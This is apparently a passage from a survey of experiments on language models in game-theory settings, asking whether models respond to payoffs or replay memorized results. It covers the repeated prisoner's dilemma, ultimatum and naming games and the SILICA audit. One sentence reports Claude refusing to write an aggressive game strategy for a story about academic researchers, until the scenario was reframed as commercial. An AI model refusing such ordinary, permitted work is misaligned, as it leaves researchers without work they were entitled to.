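The total scores near zero, which the researchers connect with this even mixture, are weak evidence of a failure to adapt. One player's gain is always the other's loss, so two copies of a model average zero between them however they play. Every move also earns zero on average against a program that plays the equilibrium. How often a model chose each move and how it scored against an opponent with an exploitable pattern are more informative.

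The third and hardest variant combined the reversed winners with the 3-point outcome. Mistral Large and some of the models with thinking turned on needed nearly all 24 rounds to find a good reply to their opponent. Extended reasoning had accompanied a clear response to payoffs in Claude Sonnet 4's Stag Hunt, but it did not reliably help when a familiar game changed in two ways at once.

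## Changing the horizon and the payoffs in repeated play

In a repeated game, an experimenter can change the incentives without changing the labels or the payoff table, because the better choice also depends on how likely another round is. A player who defects now may lose the partner's cooperation later, but this matters little if the two probably won't meet again. A model that responds to incentives should therefore cooperate less as the game becomes more likely to end, and also as cooperating means giving up a larger payoff.

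Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, tested both predictions on Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B, all since superseded. The prompt described an interaction with another agent over several rounds, with options L and R and the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. It never named the game, and L and R lack the associations that kept Ong's models choosing "cooperate" after the word had changed meaning.

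### A strategy from five questions

Most experiments on repeated games let a model play an opponent and record the moves, but different strategies can produce the same record.

Pal and colleagues instead asked for a single move in each of five situations: the first round, and a later round after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous one. They put each question to each model 50 times. The share of L answers in each situation gives five probabilities, which together make a complete strategy for a player who remembers only the last round. One can then calculate how that strategy would do against any opponent, including opponents the model never met. The table shows how many times out of 50 each model cooperated by choosing L:

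| Model | First round | After both cooperated | After only the partner defected | After only the model defected | After both defected | Closest known strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | Forgiver |
| Gemini | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 | Win-stay, lose-shift |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Grim |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 27 | 50 | Between Forgiver and win-stay, lose-shift |
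| Llama | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 | Generous tit-for-tat |

Forgiver defects only in the round after the partner defected against it. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move if that move earned 5 or 3 points and switches if it earned 1 or 0. Grim cooperates until someone defects, then always defects. Generous tit-for-tat copies the partner's last move but sometimes overlooks a defection. Some of the matches between the models' behavior and these strategies are only approximate. For example, win-stay, lose-shift always cooperates after mutual defection, but Gemini did so in fewer than half of its answers.

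Like Lorè and Heydari's 300 runs, the 50 repetitions test only one wording of each question, and the researchers chose settings that make a model's answers nearly deterministic.

L always meant cooperation and always came first, so the models might have chosen it for its letter or position. A one-shot version of the prompt makes this unlikely for most of them. It kept the letters and payoffs but added that there would be no further interaction. Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 each chose R all 50 times and Gemini chose it 42 times, while Llama still chose L every time.

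Four of the five models responded strongly to whether the game would continue, but they could have done so from memory, because their moves match the two textbook answers. Smaller changes in the incentives are more informative because textbooks don't have a ready answer for each one.

### What a shorter game should change

The researchers next added a sentence saying the interaction would end after each round with probability 0.01, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5. Claude gave the same answers at all four values, so it always played Forgiver. Whether that makes sense depends on how much a partner can earn against Forgiver.

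Suppose the partner always defects. Claude cooperates in the first round, so the partner earns 5 points. Claude then retaliates, and the partner earns 1. After this mutual defection Claude cooperates again, so the partner's points keep alternating between 5 and 1, whereas a partner who always cooperates earns 3 every round.

Both partners have the same total after an even number of rounds, and the defector is 2 points ahead after an odd number. If the game never ends, this lead doesn't affect the average, which is 3 points a round for both. If it can end, the defector may finish ahead but never behind.

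If *d* is the probability of another round, the cooperator expects 3/(1 − *d*) points in total and the defector expects (5 + *d*)/(1 − *d*²). The defector's advantage is 2/(1 + *d*), which is positive for every *d*. In the simulation behind the last column of the table below, Pal and colleagues drew a million random strategies with one round of memory and counted how many would earn more against Claude's strategy than a copy of Claude would.

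| Stopping probability | Expected points from always cooperating | Expected points from always defecting | Random strategies that beat a copy of Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 300 | 301.0 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 30 | 31.1 | 22% |
| 0.2 | 15 | 16.1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 6 | 7.3 | 100% |

At 0.01, a partner gains almost nothing by defecting, so Claude has little reason to change its strategy. At 0.5, a constant defector earns 22 per cent more than a cooperator, but Claude ignored this incentive and kept the same strategy. General concern for the partner is an unlikely explanation, because Claude defected every time in the one-shot game.

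Claude's strategy also changed when the prompt included the last two rounds instead of one. Its answers in that version imply that it would defect twice after an opponent's defection before trying to cooperate again. A constant defector would then earn 5, 1, 1, 5, 1, 1 and so on, averaging 2.33 points a round, which is less than it would earn by cooperating in a long game. Some of the weakness in Claude's play may therefore come from showing it only one round of history. The researchers did not combine the longer history with different stopping probabilities.

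Grim sustains cooperation better in short games. A partner who defects against it earns 5 points once and then 1 in every later round. At a stopping probability of 0.5, the players can expect one more round, so defecting earns an average of 6 points, the same as cooperating. No strategy can punish a defector more severely, since a player who keeps defecting always gets at least 1 point a round. So with these payoffs, selfish players cannot sustain cooperation once the stopping probability is above 0.5.

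Llama played almost exactly Grim at all four probabilities, so its strategy was an equilibrium each time. But it played the same way at 0.01 as at 0.5. It had been more forgiving when the prompt mentioned only "several rounds", so mentioning an ending seems to have been enough to make it switch to Grim.

Gemini and GPT-5 did cooperate less as the stopping probability rose, as expected. Between the lowest and highest stopping probabilities, GPT-5's rate of cooperation after it alone had defected fell from 86 to 18 per cent, and its rate after mutual defection fell from 100 to 64 per cent. Gemini cooperated in the first round 98 per cent of the time when the stopping probability was 0.01. Two tables in the supplement disagree on the figure at 0.5, giving 20 and 46 per cent, but both show a steady fall. Neither model's strategy was an equilibrium at any of the four stopping probabilities. GPT-4o's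 answers changed without a clear pattern.

### Raising the cost of cooperation

In another series, the payoff for mutual cooperation was 10 and for cooperating with a defector 0. Defecting against a cooperator paid 10 + *x*, and mutual defection paid *x*. Whatever the partner does, cooperating costs a player *x* points and gives the partner 10. The researchers raised *x* from 0 to 10 in steps of one. The first number in each cell below is how often out of 50 the model cooperated in the first round, and the second is how often it cooperated after mutual defection:

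| Model | *x* = 0 | *x* = 3 | *x* = 6 | *x* = 9 | *x* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 50, 0 |
| Gemini | 50, 50 | 50, 12 | 31, 0 | 5, 0 | 14, 0 |
| GPT-4o | 50, 50 | 50, 2 | 50, 1 | 48, 0 | 50, 0 |
| GPT-5 | 50, 50 | 50, 48 | 50, 24 | 48, 24 | 8, 0 |
| Llama | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 50, 28 | 50, 19 | 50, 13 |

This is some of the best evidence that models use the payoffs. The letters and wording stayed the same, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma for every *x* from 1 to 9, so a model could not work out when to become less forgiving just by recognizing the game. Gemini and GPT-5 became less cooperative fairly steadily as *x* rose, while Claude did not react until *x* reached 10.

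At *x* = 10 the two players' combined total is 20 points whatever they do. Cooperating gives 10 of a player's own points to the partner, and mutual defection gives each player the same score as mutual cooperation. Neither self-interest nor concern for the total is a reason to cooperate, even in repeated play. Yet Claude, GPT-4o and Llama opened with L all 50 times. They may have followed the familiar advice to start by cooperating, or they may have favoured the option listed first. Claude did stop cooperating after mutual defection, so a model's choices can evidently depend on the payoffs in one situation and not in another.

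### A known last round

The five models also played actual games, one for each of the fifteen possible pairings, including each model against itself. When told that the interaction would last at least ten rounds, every model cooperated throughout. When told that it would last exactly ten, GPT-5 defected in the last round of every game it played. The other four still never defected, giving up points for no later benefit.

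Pal and colleagues note that none of the models used backward induction, which would have meant defecting from the start. For GPT-5, not using it was hardly a mistake. Against a partner that cooperates until someone defects, waiting until round ten to defect earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32 points, while defecting from round nine onward earns 8 × 3 + 5 + 1 = 30. Defecting earlier would have earned more only against a copy of itself, and GPT-5 did not know whom it was playing.

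GPT-5 ran at a high reasoning setting, which may have helped it notice the last round. But people also often defect at the end of such games, so the model could instead have learned the pattern from published experiments. A model that memorized the pattern could defect in the last round even when it has no incentive to. SILICA, an audit for memorized experiments, raises this concern.

### Nine one-sentence goals

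The researchers also added single sentences to the original prompt. The table gives the closest known strategy for each model:

| Added sentence | Claude | Gemini | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Try to get more points than the other agent." | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Grim |
| "Exploit the other agent as much as possible." | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect |
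| "Maximize your own number of points." | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Win-stay, lose-shift | Grim |
| "Think about winning." | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Grim | Grim |
| "Play like a pro." | Win-stay, lose-shift | Grim | Grim | Win-stay, lose-shift | Grim |
| "Accumulate many points, but do not exploit." | Always cooperate | Forgiver | Always cooperate | Forgiver | Forgiver |
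| "Maximize your points, keep in mind the other's welfare." | Forgiver | Always cooperate | Forgiver | Forgiver | Forgiver |
| "Think about fair outcomes." | Forgiver | Always cooperate | Forgiver | Forgiver | Forgiver |
| "Be a saint." | Always cooperate | Always cooperate | Always cooperate | Always cooperate | Forgiver |

Pal and colleagues call all of these sentences framings, but most of them are instructions. "Exploit the other agent", for example, tells the model what to aim for rather than redescribing the game. A model that then defects is following the instruction, so its choice gives little evidence of how it would behave without it.

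A new goal can also change which move is best. If a player wants only to finish ahead, only the difference between the two scores matters. A player gains 5 points on the partner by defecting against a cooperator and loses 5 by cooperating with a defector, and the gap stays the same when both make the same move. Defection is the better move in every round, however long the game lasts, because a player who always defects can never fall behind. The four models that always defected when told to outscore the other agent therefore chose a good strategy for that goal.

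When told to maximize their own points, Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o switched to defecting almost everywhere. The instruction should have made much less difference, because the prompt already defined the reward as the total number of points. Defecting that much is also a poor way to earn points in a long game. In a calculated tournament among the five strategies, with an expected length of 100 rounds, these three averaged 1.36 points a round and Llama's Grim averaged 1.79. Without the instruction, all five had averaged more than 2.9. The word "maximize" may have prompted the models to give the answer to the one-shot game.

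That complicates the usual way of handling ambiguous cooperation, which is to tell the model to care only about its own points. Pal and colleagues did not give this instruction when they varied the horizon and the cost of cooperation, so some of the cooperation they observed could reflect concern for the partner.

"Play like a pro" is the closest of the nine to a mere frame, since it sets no particular goal. It still reduced the number of cooperative answers after the model alone had defected, from 50 to 5 for Claude and from 49 to 0 for Llama.

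### Do unfamiliar opponents rule out recall?

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) make the stronger claim that models reason about the repeated prisoner's dilemma rather than merely recalling what others have written about it. They ran seven tournaments in which a match had a 10, 25 or 75 per cent chance of ending after each round. Most tournaments began with 24 players: two copies each of ten classic programs, such as tit-for-tat, one OpenAI model and one Google model. Over five phases, players with higher scores gained copies and those with lower scores could die out. The researchers gave the models the payoffs, the stopping probability and the history of the match, and told them to maximize their total score. The models wrote a short rationale before each choice of C or D, producing nearly 32,000 rationales in all.

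Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that memory is of limited use here, partly because the literature does not cover matches between language models. But 20 of the 24 starting players were programs that the literature covers at length. Only one tournament consisted mostly of language models, with 12 of its 20 players coming from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Even there, a model can remember tit-for-tat and use it against an unfamiliar opponent, because the rule depends only on the opponent's last move.

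The changing horizon is better evidence. These are the cooperation rates of the two newer models in the main tournaments:

| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% |

The payoffs were again 5, 3, 1 and 0, so selfish players cannot sustain cooperation when the chance of ending is 75 per cent. The collapse in Gemini's cooperation therefore matches the incentives. Hostile opponents cannot explain it, because about three quarters of the moves in such short matches are opening moves, made before the opponent has done anything. Gemini 2.5 Pro also cooperated less in shorter games when Pal and colleagues tested it with different letters and a different prompt. This agreement makes it more likely that Gemini models of that generation used the stated horizon.

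This result does not show that the models worked out the answer from scratch. They could have recalled that a short future favours defection, one of the best-known lessons of the literature, and applied it to the number in the prompt. They would still be responding to incentives, but by relying on memory. Each condition also ran only once.

GPT-4o mini seems to have played in much the same way whether matches were long or short. Payne and Alloui-Cros describe it as becoming more cooperative as matches got shorter, but its higher cooperation rate may only reflect the length of the matches. The model usually opened with cooperation, and a short match leaves few rounds in which to retaliate. After a round in which only its opponent had defected, it cooperated 16 per cent of the time in the longest matches and 17 per cent in the shortest. In the 75 per cent tournament, its copies had died out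 by the third phase.

Payne and Alloui-Cros also use the models' written rationales as evidence. Two other language models sorted a tenth of the rationales by whether they mentioned the horizon or the opponent's strategy. Payne and Alloui-Cros report that Gemini considered the horizon in about 94 per cent of its rationales and OpenAI's models in 76 per cent, but their breakdown by tournament adds up to only 70 and 58 per cent. They conclude that this reasoning shaped the models' choices.

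In the 25 per cent tournaments, Gemini cooperated in 62.5 per cent of the sampled decisions that mentioned the horizon and 81.6 per cent of those that did not, which fits the view that reasoning about the horizon influenced its choices. In the 10 per cent tournaments the two rates were almost equal, and in the 75 per cent tournament nearly every rationale mentioned the horizon, which left almost nothing to compare. Even the difference at 25 per cent could have another cause, since a model that was going to retaliate anyway might mention the approaching end as a further justification.

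A model can also mention the horizon without using it to make its choice. In one rationale, GPT-4o mini noted the 75 per cent chance that the match would end, then chose to cooperate because doing so could build trust. A more direct test would alter the horizon stated in a rationale and check whether the choice changed.

### The same game in larger numbers

A model that responds to incentives should also behave the same way when the payoff numbers change but the incentives don't. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* tested this by multiplying every payoff by the same number, from 0.01 to 1,000. In the game, a ten-round police interrogation, players had to minimize penalties that were 0, 2, 6 and 10 before scaling. The largest penalty therefore ranged from 0.1 to 10,000. Five models played copies of themselves in five languages, making 200,000 decisions in total.

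The first two columns of numbers give each model's lowest and highest cooperation rates across the ten scales, averaged over the languages. The last two give the gap between lowest and highest, in percentage points, for the languages in which it was smallest and largest:

| Model | Lowest rate (%) | Highest rate (%) | Smallest gap by language | Largest gap by language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37 | 45 | 13 (Vietnamese) | 31 (French) |
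| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44 | 68 | 23 (French) | 45 (English) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68 | 87 | 16 (Chinese) | 41 (English) |
| Qwen3 235B | 40 | 49 | 8 (French) | 16 (English) |
| Grok 4.20 | 27 | 91 | 38 (Chinese) | 86 (English) |

Chance alone produces some gap between the highest and lowest of ten rates, especially within a single language, where each rate is based on 40 games. But when the researchers randomly shuffled the scales, gaps as large as the overall ones almost never appeared for any model. Grok's cooperation rate changed by far the most. In English, it cooperated in 14 per cent of its decisions at the smallest scale and nearly all of them at the largest.

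If a player places a fixed value on something other than the penalties, changing their scale could justify some change in how often the player cooperates. For example, a prisoner who values loyalty might accept an extra penalty of 0.04 for its sake but not one of 4,000, and so would cooperate less as the penalties grew. Qwen's cooperation rate fell slightly, from 48 per cent at the smallest scale to 41 per cent at the largest, but GPT's rose from 44 to 65 per cent and Grok's from 27 to 87 per cent.

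The languages are hard to compare because the Arabic and Chinese prompts called the numbers penalties and then told the model to maximize its reward. If a model took this to mean that higher numbers were better, the action counted as cooperative would be dominant, scoring 10 rather than 6 against a defector and 2 rather than 0 against a cooperator. The wording stayed the same at every scale, so results can still be compared across scales within each language.

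The prompts also told each player that it was either cooperative or selfish. Qwen cooperated 7 per cent of the time when told it was cooperative and 80 per cent when told it was selfish. The researchers suggest that Qwen may have interpreted "cooperating" as helping the police. Claude and Gemini cooperated more at the larger scales when told they were cooperative, but less when no penalty was above 1.

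These results weaken some of the evidence that models respond to the cost of cooperation. When Pal and colleagues raised *x* from 0 to 10, the largest payoff also rose from 10 to 20, and they did not test larger numbers with the same incentives. Larger numbers alone are unlikely to explain the fairly steady declines of Gemini and GPT-5, but they could explain some of Llama's more erratic changes.

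### Strategies written before play

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) had models write a whole strategy in advance. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet described their strategies in English, and GPT-4o turned the descriptions into programs, so a reader can inspect exactly what each strategy does. The programs then played matches of 1,000 rounds with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

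The researchers requested aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, 25 of each from each model, with three kinds of prompt. The default prompt explained the game and asked for a strategy. A second version also had the model criticize its draft and rewrite it. In the third, the model first planned for a real-world situation, such as a negotiation over trade protocols, without any game-theory terms. It then received the rules of the game and adapted its plan to them. The table gives the average points per round for the first strategy named in each row:

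| Match | Default | Criticize and rewrite | Story first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, aggressive against cooperative | 2.09 | 2.57 | 2.29 |
| GPT-4o, cooperative against cooperative | 3.00 | 2.99 | 2.82 |
| Claude, aggressive against cooperative | 1.42 | 2.18 | 2.24 |
| Claude, cooperative against cooperative | 2.99 | 2.86 | 2.64 |

Under the default prompt, Claude's cooperative strategies earned 1.57 points more than its aggressive ones against a cooperative partner. Starting with a story cut this gap to 0.40. Mistakes also lowered scores less with the story. When one move in ten flipped at random, the average score when two cooperative strategies played each other fell from 2.99 to 2.07 under the default prompt, but only from 2.64 to 2.51 with the story.

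The prompt also affected which of GPT-4o's strategies survived in a population where successful players gradually replaced others. When eight of the twelve players started out aggressive, the aggressive type took over in 66 of 100 runs with the default prompt, about what chance alone would produce, and in 35 with the story.

These differences come from more than wording, since two of the three prompts also gave the model an extra step to plan or revise. Willis and colleagues never changed the payoffs, so their results cannot show whether the payoffs affected the strategies. Recall probably played a large part, since the cooperative and neutral strategies mostly opened with cooperation and then followed something like tit-for-tat. Even when the prompt began with a story, the models seemed to recognize the underlying game and apply memorized strategies.

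Claude often refused to write an aggressive strategy for an early story in which academic researchers could share their findings with a colleague or hide them. The refusals stopped when the experimenters moved a similar situation to commercial engineering.

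## SILICA: an audit for memorized experiments

A 2025 dispute was also about whether models work out their moves or remember them. It concerned a game in which players try to pick the same name, and neither side could settle it because the usual advice for that game is also the best move under its payoffs. SILICA, an audit that Bin Tareaf released in August 2026, changes the payoffs of famous experiments so that the remembered move is no longer the one the incentives favor.

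### A dispute about conventions

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 copies of a language model play a naming game. A program repeatedly paired two copies at random, and each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each copy saw only its own last five interactions, and the prompt described a game between two players. The whole group still ended up using one letter with all four models tested, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers concluded that the convention emerged from local interactions alone.

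Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, suggested instead that the models were probably trained on accounts of such experiments and may be reproducing a result from their training data. To check, they gave the rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether the setup resembled any theory in social science, what to do after a success, and how the game would end. Most models identified the setup as a coordination game and advised repeating a successful choice, and many also predicted that play would settle on one option. Barrie and Törnberg also objected that the simulation's code narrows a player's list of names to the matching one after a success, which makes further matches likely.

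Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered that this rule is standard in naming games and explains only why a pair agrees, not how pairs that first settle on different names later come to share one. To address the main charge, data leakage, they asked models whether they were playing against one opponent or a whole population, and every answer was one opponent. They argue that a model that gives this answer is not drawing on the naming-game literature, which is mostly about large groups. And if each pair had kept the first name it agreed on, as GPT-4.1 had recommended to the critics, the group would have stayed divided.

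They also point to an experiment in which they planted agents that always picked a different letter. Large enough minorities overturned the established convention, which should not happen if the models were heading for a fixed result. The share needed ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the letter. In experiments with people, the share was about 25 per cent, so the models were not reproducing the published figure either.

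This is good evidence against a memorized ending, but weaker evidence against a memorized rule. In a test with two letters, Llama 3.1 70B repeated its first choice 99.4 per cent of the time after a match and switched 97.3 per cent of the time after a mismatch. It could have learned that habit from textbooks on two-player coordination. Agents with this habit would still carry letters from one partner to the next, and a stubborn minority could get them to switch to its letter. But a model could work out the same rule from the payoffs in the prompt, so we can't tell from its play in the ordinary game where the rule came from.

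Barrie and Törnberg suggest inventing a game that no model can have read about, though researchers would then also need a new finding about people for comparison. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, similarly proposes that before testing any model, researchers search the major public training datasets to confirm that the game's payoffs and names do not appear there.

### Four versions of each game

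Bin Tareaf describes SILICA as carrying out Teo's proposal, but SILICA is a different test because it keeps the famous games and alters them. It covers a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game in which players can pay to punish each other, a set of bargaining games, the naming game and the 11–20 money-request game. Twelve models with downloadable weights, seven of them from the Qwen family, completed 9,115 runs on a single consumer graphics card.

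The first version of each game is the standard one. The second has a new story and new labels but the same payoffs, and the third has a new surface and different numbers. The fourth changes the payoffs so that the published result no longer pays:

| Game | Standard payoffs | Contradictory payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Defecting is dominant in a single round | Cooperating is dominant |
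| Naming game | Players gain by choosing the same name | Players gain by choosing different names |
| Ultimatum game | A responder who rejects an offer gets nothing | A responder who rejects an offer gets 40 points |
| 11–20 game | Bonus for asking for one less than the other player | Bonus for asking for more than the other player |

In the 11–20 game, each player asks for between 11 and 20 points and receives that amount, plus 20 more if the request is exactly one less than the other player's. A player who expects the other to ask for 20 should ask for 19, a player who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on. People most often choose 17. If the bonus goes to the higher request instead, the same kind of reasoning leads to 20.

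Results from the standard versions of the games already count against the idea that models simply replay human results. In prisoner's dilemma experiments, people typically cooperate between 20 and 50 per cent of the time, whereas ten of the twelve models cooperated in at least 73 per cent of rounds and the other two in at most 7 per cent. In the public goods game, people start by contributing about half their points and gradually give less. Eight of eleven models matched the human starting point, but none matched the human final round, and seven contributed more at the end than at the beginning. If the models were reproducing memorized material, it was more likely strategy advice than data on human behaviour.

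The contradictory dilemma produced a clearer sign of recitation. Qwen3-32B cooperated in all of the first nine rounds, then defected in 32 per cent of final rounds. People often defect at the end of an ordinary repeated dilemma, but here defecting loses points even in the last round. Three of the ten models with usable results defected in the final round without any incentive to. The nine cooperative rounds do not show that Qwen3-32B was responding to the new payoffs, since it also cooperated 95 per cent of the time in the ordinary game. It most likely defected late because it recalled the familiar endgame, though it could also have done so to finish ahead of its partner.

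### Asking a model what it recognizes

SILICA also includes a recognition probe. In a separate session, the model reads the instructions and says whether it can name the experiment. Bin Tareaf found that recognition predicted none of the behavioural measures.

Language models, especially newer and larger ones, can often identify an experiment from its instructions. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) reports an audit of 576 published simulations. Six leading models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, read the instructions and guessed what each study was about. They were right in 65 per cent of cases overall, about 84 per cent for social dilemmas and other strategic games, and about 95 per cent for bargaining games. In an earlier pilot with older models and 39 papers, the overall figure was 51 per cent.

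*Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (Gao, Burtch and colleagues, 2024) used a more demanding probe, asking models to write out an experiment's instructions from memory. The models were right 75 to 100 per cent of the time for the beauty contest, a famous game in which players try to guess a fraction of the group's average guess, but no model was right more than 2.9 per cent of the time for the less famous 11–20 game. Both games test how many steps ahead a player reasons. Earlier studies had found that models matched or outperformed people in the beauty contest, but in the 11–20 game most of the models that Gao and colleagues tested asked for 19 or 20, which takes at most one step of reasoning.

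This pattern suggests that memory helped in the famous game. But the two games differ in other ways (asking for 20 is also the safest choice in the 11–20 game). A model may also have memorized an experiment's result without being able to reproduce its instructions.

*The PIMMUR Principles* also reports evidence that recognition changes behaviour. In one experiment, agents decided whether to treat each other as friends or enemies. A well-known theory holds that such relationships tend toward balance, so that two friends share their enemies. When the prompt listed all the relationships, which made the theory easy to recognize, 61 per cent of the resulting groups were balanced. When the agents had to infer the relationships from conversation, 34 per cent were balanced. However, not having the list would also have made balance harder to reach, even for agents trying to reach it.

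SILICA's null result is also inconclusive. It comes from comparing twelve models that differ in many ways besides what they recognize, so the comparison could easily hide an effect within each model. The probe may also prompt a model to look for a resemblance that did not affect its earlier moves. A stronger test would make the game harder for the same model to recognize while keeping the payoffs the same. Ong came close to this by removing only the game's name, which made GPT-4o much more likely to adapt to the swapped labels.

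### Changes of form and changes of content

Besides the four versions, SILICA varies one detail of the standard setup at a time. Some variations change only the form of what an agent reads. The description of its character becomes a table, the record of past rounds becomes a story, or the two actions are listed in reverse order. Others change the content, for example by giving the agent a selfish character, calling the actions "acting fairly" and "exploiting", or telling the model to reason step by step. Changes in form shifted behaviour significantly in 8 of 71 comparisons, and changes in content did so in 56 of 111.

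Both fractions probably overstate how fragile the models are. Bin Tareaf excluded every comparison in which all the runs gave the same result, because such cases carry no statistical evidence. But a model that cooperates in every round before and after a change is behaving as a robust model would. Several models cooperated in every round of the standard dilemma, so the rule may have removed many such cases.

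The content category also includes very different kinds of changes. Assigning the agent a selfish character gives it a new goal, whereas calling an action "exploiting" leaves the payoffs unchanged. Lowering the temperature does not change anything the agent reads. The 56 out of 111 figure therefore does not show how often models respond to irrelevant wording.

Swapping the order of the two actions lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points, from 85 to about 27 per cent, and Llama 3.1 8B's by 40. *GT-HarmBench* found that larger models also respond to the order of options. When a table replaced the sentence describing each agent's character, the share of runs in which groups of Phi-3 agents formed a convention fell from 90 per cent to zero. None of these changes adds information about the game, and memory of the experiment would not explain their effects either.

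Instructing Qwen3-8B to reason step by step reduced its cooperation by 99 percentage points, from every round to almost none. Either calculation or recall could explain the change, as in the experiments of Lekeas and Stamatopoulos.

### A guaranteed 40 points

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of 100 points. If the responder accepts, they split the points as proposed; otherwise, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about points should accept any positive offer, but people often reject offers below about 30. The game is an obvious candidate for contamination. In informal tests in early 2024, Flint Ashery and colleagues found that most models, when asked, cited the existing literature as the basis for their choices.

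When rejecting guarantees 40 points, a responder that follows the payoffs rejects offers below 40 and accepts offers above it. A responder that repeats the human result still switches at about 30. Only offers between 30 and 40 distinguish the two, since both would accept an offer of 50, for example. Because each model played both roles and many never make offers in that range, seven of the nine models in the original design never faced one.

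Bin Tareaf therefore replaced the proposer with a fixed schedule of nine offers from 10 to 50, including 33 and 37, and repeated each offer twenty times under both sets of payoffs. The schedule shows each model's threshold, the offer at which it switches from rejecting to accepting.

R1-Distill, the only model in the group with special training in reasoning, put its threshold in the right place. With the guarantee, it rejected offers of 10 to 37 more than 95 per cent of the time and accepted offers of 40 and above. The other models did worse:

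| Model | Threshold when rejecting pays 0 | Threshold when rejecting pays 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33 | 40 |
| Qwen3-14B | 25 | 33 |
| Mistral 7B | 50 | 45 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 33 | 10 |
| Qwen3-32B | None | 30 |
| Qwen3-8B | None, accepts everything | None, accepts everything |

Bin Tareaf counts Qwen2.5-7B as moving only part of the way, which seems harsh because accepting 40 and rejecting it pay the same. A threshold of 40 therefore doesn't lower the model's payoff if applied consistently. Mistral's threshold ended closer to 40 than it began, but it moved in the wrong direction, since a payment for rejecting should never make a responder more willing to accept.

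Qwen3-32B is the main example of a memorized threshold. With the guarantee, it rejected offers up to 30 and accepted 33 and 37, giving up 7 and 3 points, so its threshold was near the human one rather than the payoff-maximizing one. But a model that had memorized the human threshold should also have used it in the ordinary game, where the human result applies, and Qwen3-32B had no threshold there.

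A mild concern for the proposer would explain both results. Suppose the responder values each of the proposer's points at one eighth of its own, and the proposer still gets nothing after a rejection. An offer of 30 is worth 30 + 70/8 = 38.75 to the responder, which is less than the guaranteed 40. An offer of 33 is worth 33 + 67/8, or about 41.4, so the responder accepts. In the ordinary game this responder accepts every offer, so it has no threshold. The schedule shows where the model switched, but not whether it was recalling how people responded or valuing the proposer's points.

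Qwen3-8B accepted 10 points even when it could have had 40 by rejecting. Bin Tareaf treats this as a failure to respond to the situation. The model could also have been reciting a different text, because accepting any positive offer is the standard theoretical answer to the ordinary game. Teo predicts that models will retrieve the theoretical solution to a famous game rather than the way humans depart from it. The training data contain both, so an audit has to specify which memorized answer it tests for.

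Average scores would have hidden most of these differences. A model that rejected all nine offers regardless of the payoffs would have made the right choice on six of them, or 67 per cent. The typical model did worse, making choices consistent with the payoffs 61 per cent of the time.

### The shuffled list of names

Bin Tareaf's first result for the naming game seemed to support Barrie and Törnberg. SILICA counts a convention as established when at least 95 per cent of the last 50 interactions match, and six models met this criterion after 50 interactions, the earliest possible point. In the five cases with a saved record, the first twenty interactions all matched, though random choice among ten names would produce a match only one time in ten. Bin Tareaf concluded that the models were retrieving a convention instead of negotiating one.

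Every agent saw the same ten names in the same order, and the winning name was always the first on the list. The program also counted any unreadable answer as a choice of the first name. Two agents that knew nothing about naming games would match every time if both picked the first name.

When each agent saw its own shuffled list, the five models needed 75 to 129 interactions to reach a convention instead of 50. They still settled on the same name, so they shared a preference for the name itself as well as for its position. Qwen2.5-7B, which is not one of the five, reached a convention in only two of three runs and took 14 to 24 times as long as with the fixed list. So the agents did negotiate when the lists were shuffled, but the fixed list had made negotiation unnecessary. Even with shuffled lists, every model that reached a convention did so faster than the simple simulated agents of the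 classic naming game, which typically need about 2,076 interactions.

A shared preference makes agreement easy for copies of one model. If each copy has a 70 per cent chance of picking the same favourite letter, two copies will match on that letter 49 per cent of the time on the first attempt. They can do this without having memorized any experiment, so fast agreement is not evidence of data leakage.

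Flint Ashery and colleagues had already dealt with both problems. They shuffled the letters for every player at every interaction, and they left A out of their main list because agents choosing from the full alphabet overwhelmingly preferred it. With that list, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2 showed no significant preference for any letter in their first choices, yet their groups still converged. SILICA's original result came from its own design and was not evidence against their findings.

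The version that rewards players for choosing different names should test the dispute more directly, because the usual advice to match the other player is wrong there. Bin Tareaf reports that agents still tended to form conventions, and takes this as evidence that the finding is robust. That is an odd reading, because agents that follow the payoffs should stop agreeing when agreement loses them points. Continued agreement could mean that they were following the usual advice anyway, as Barrie and Törnberg would expect, or that identical copies find it hard to avoid each other's favourite letter even when they try.

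### Small models and a single author

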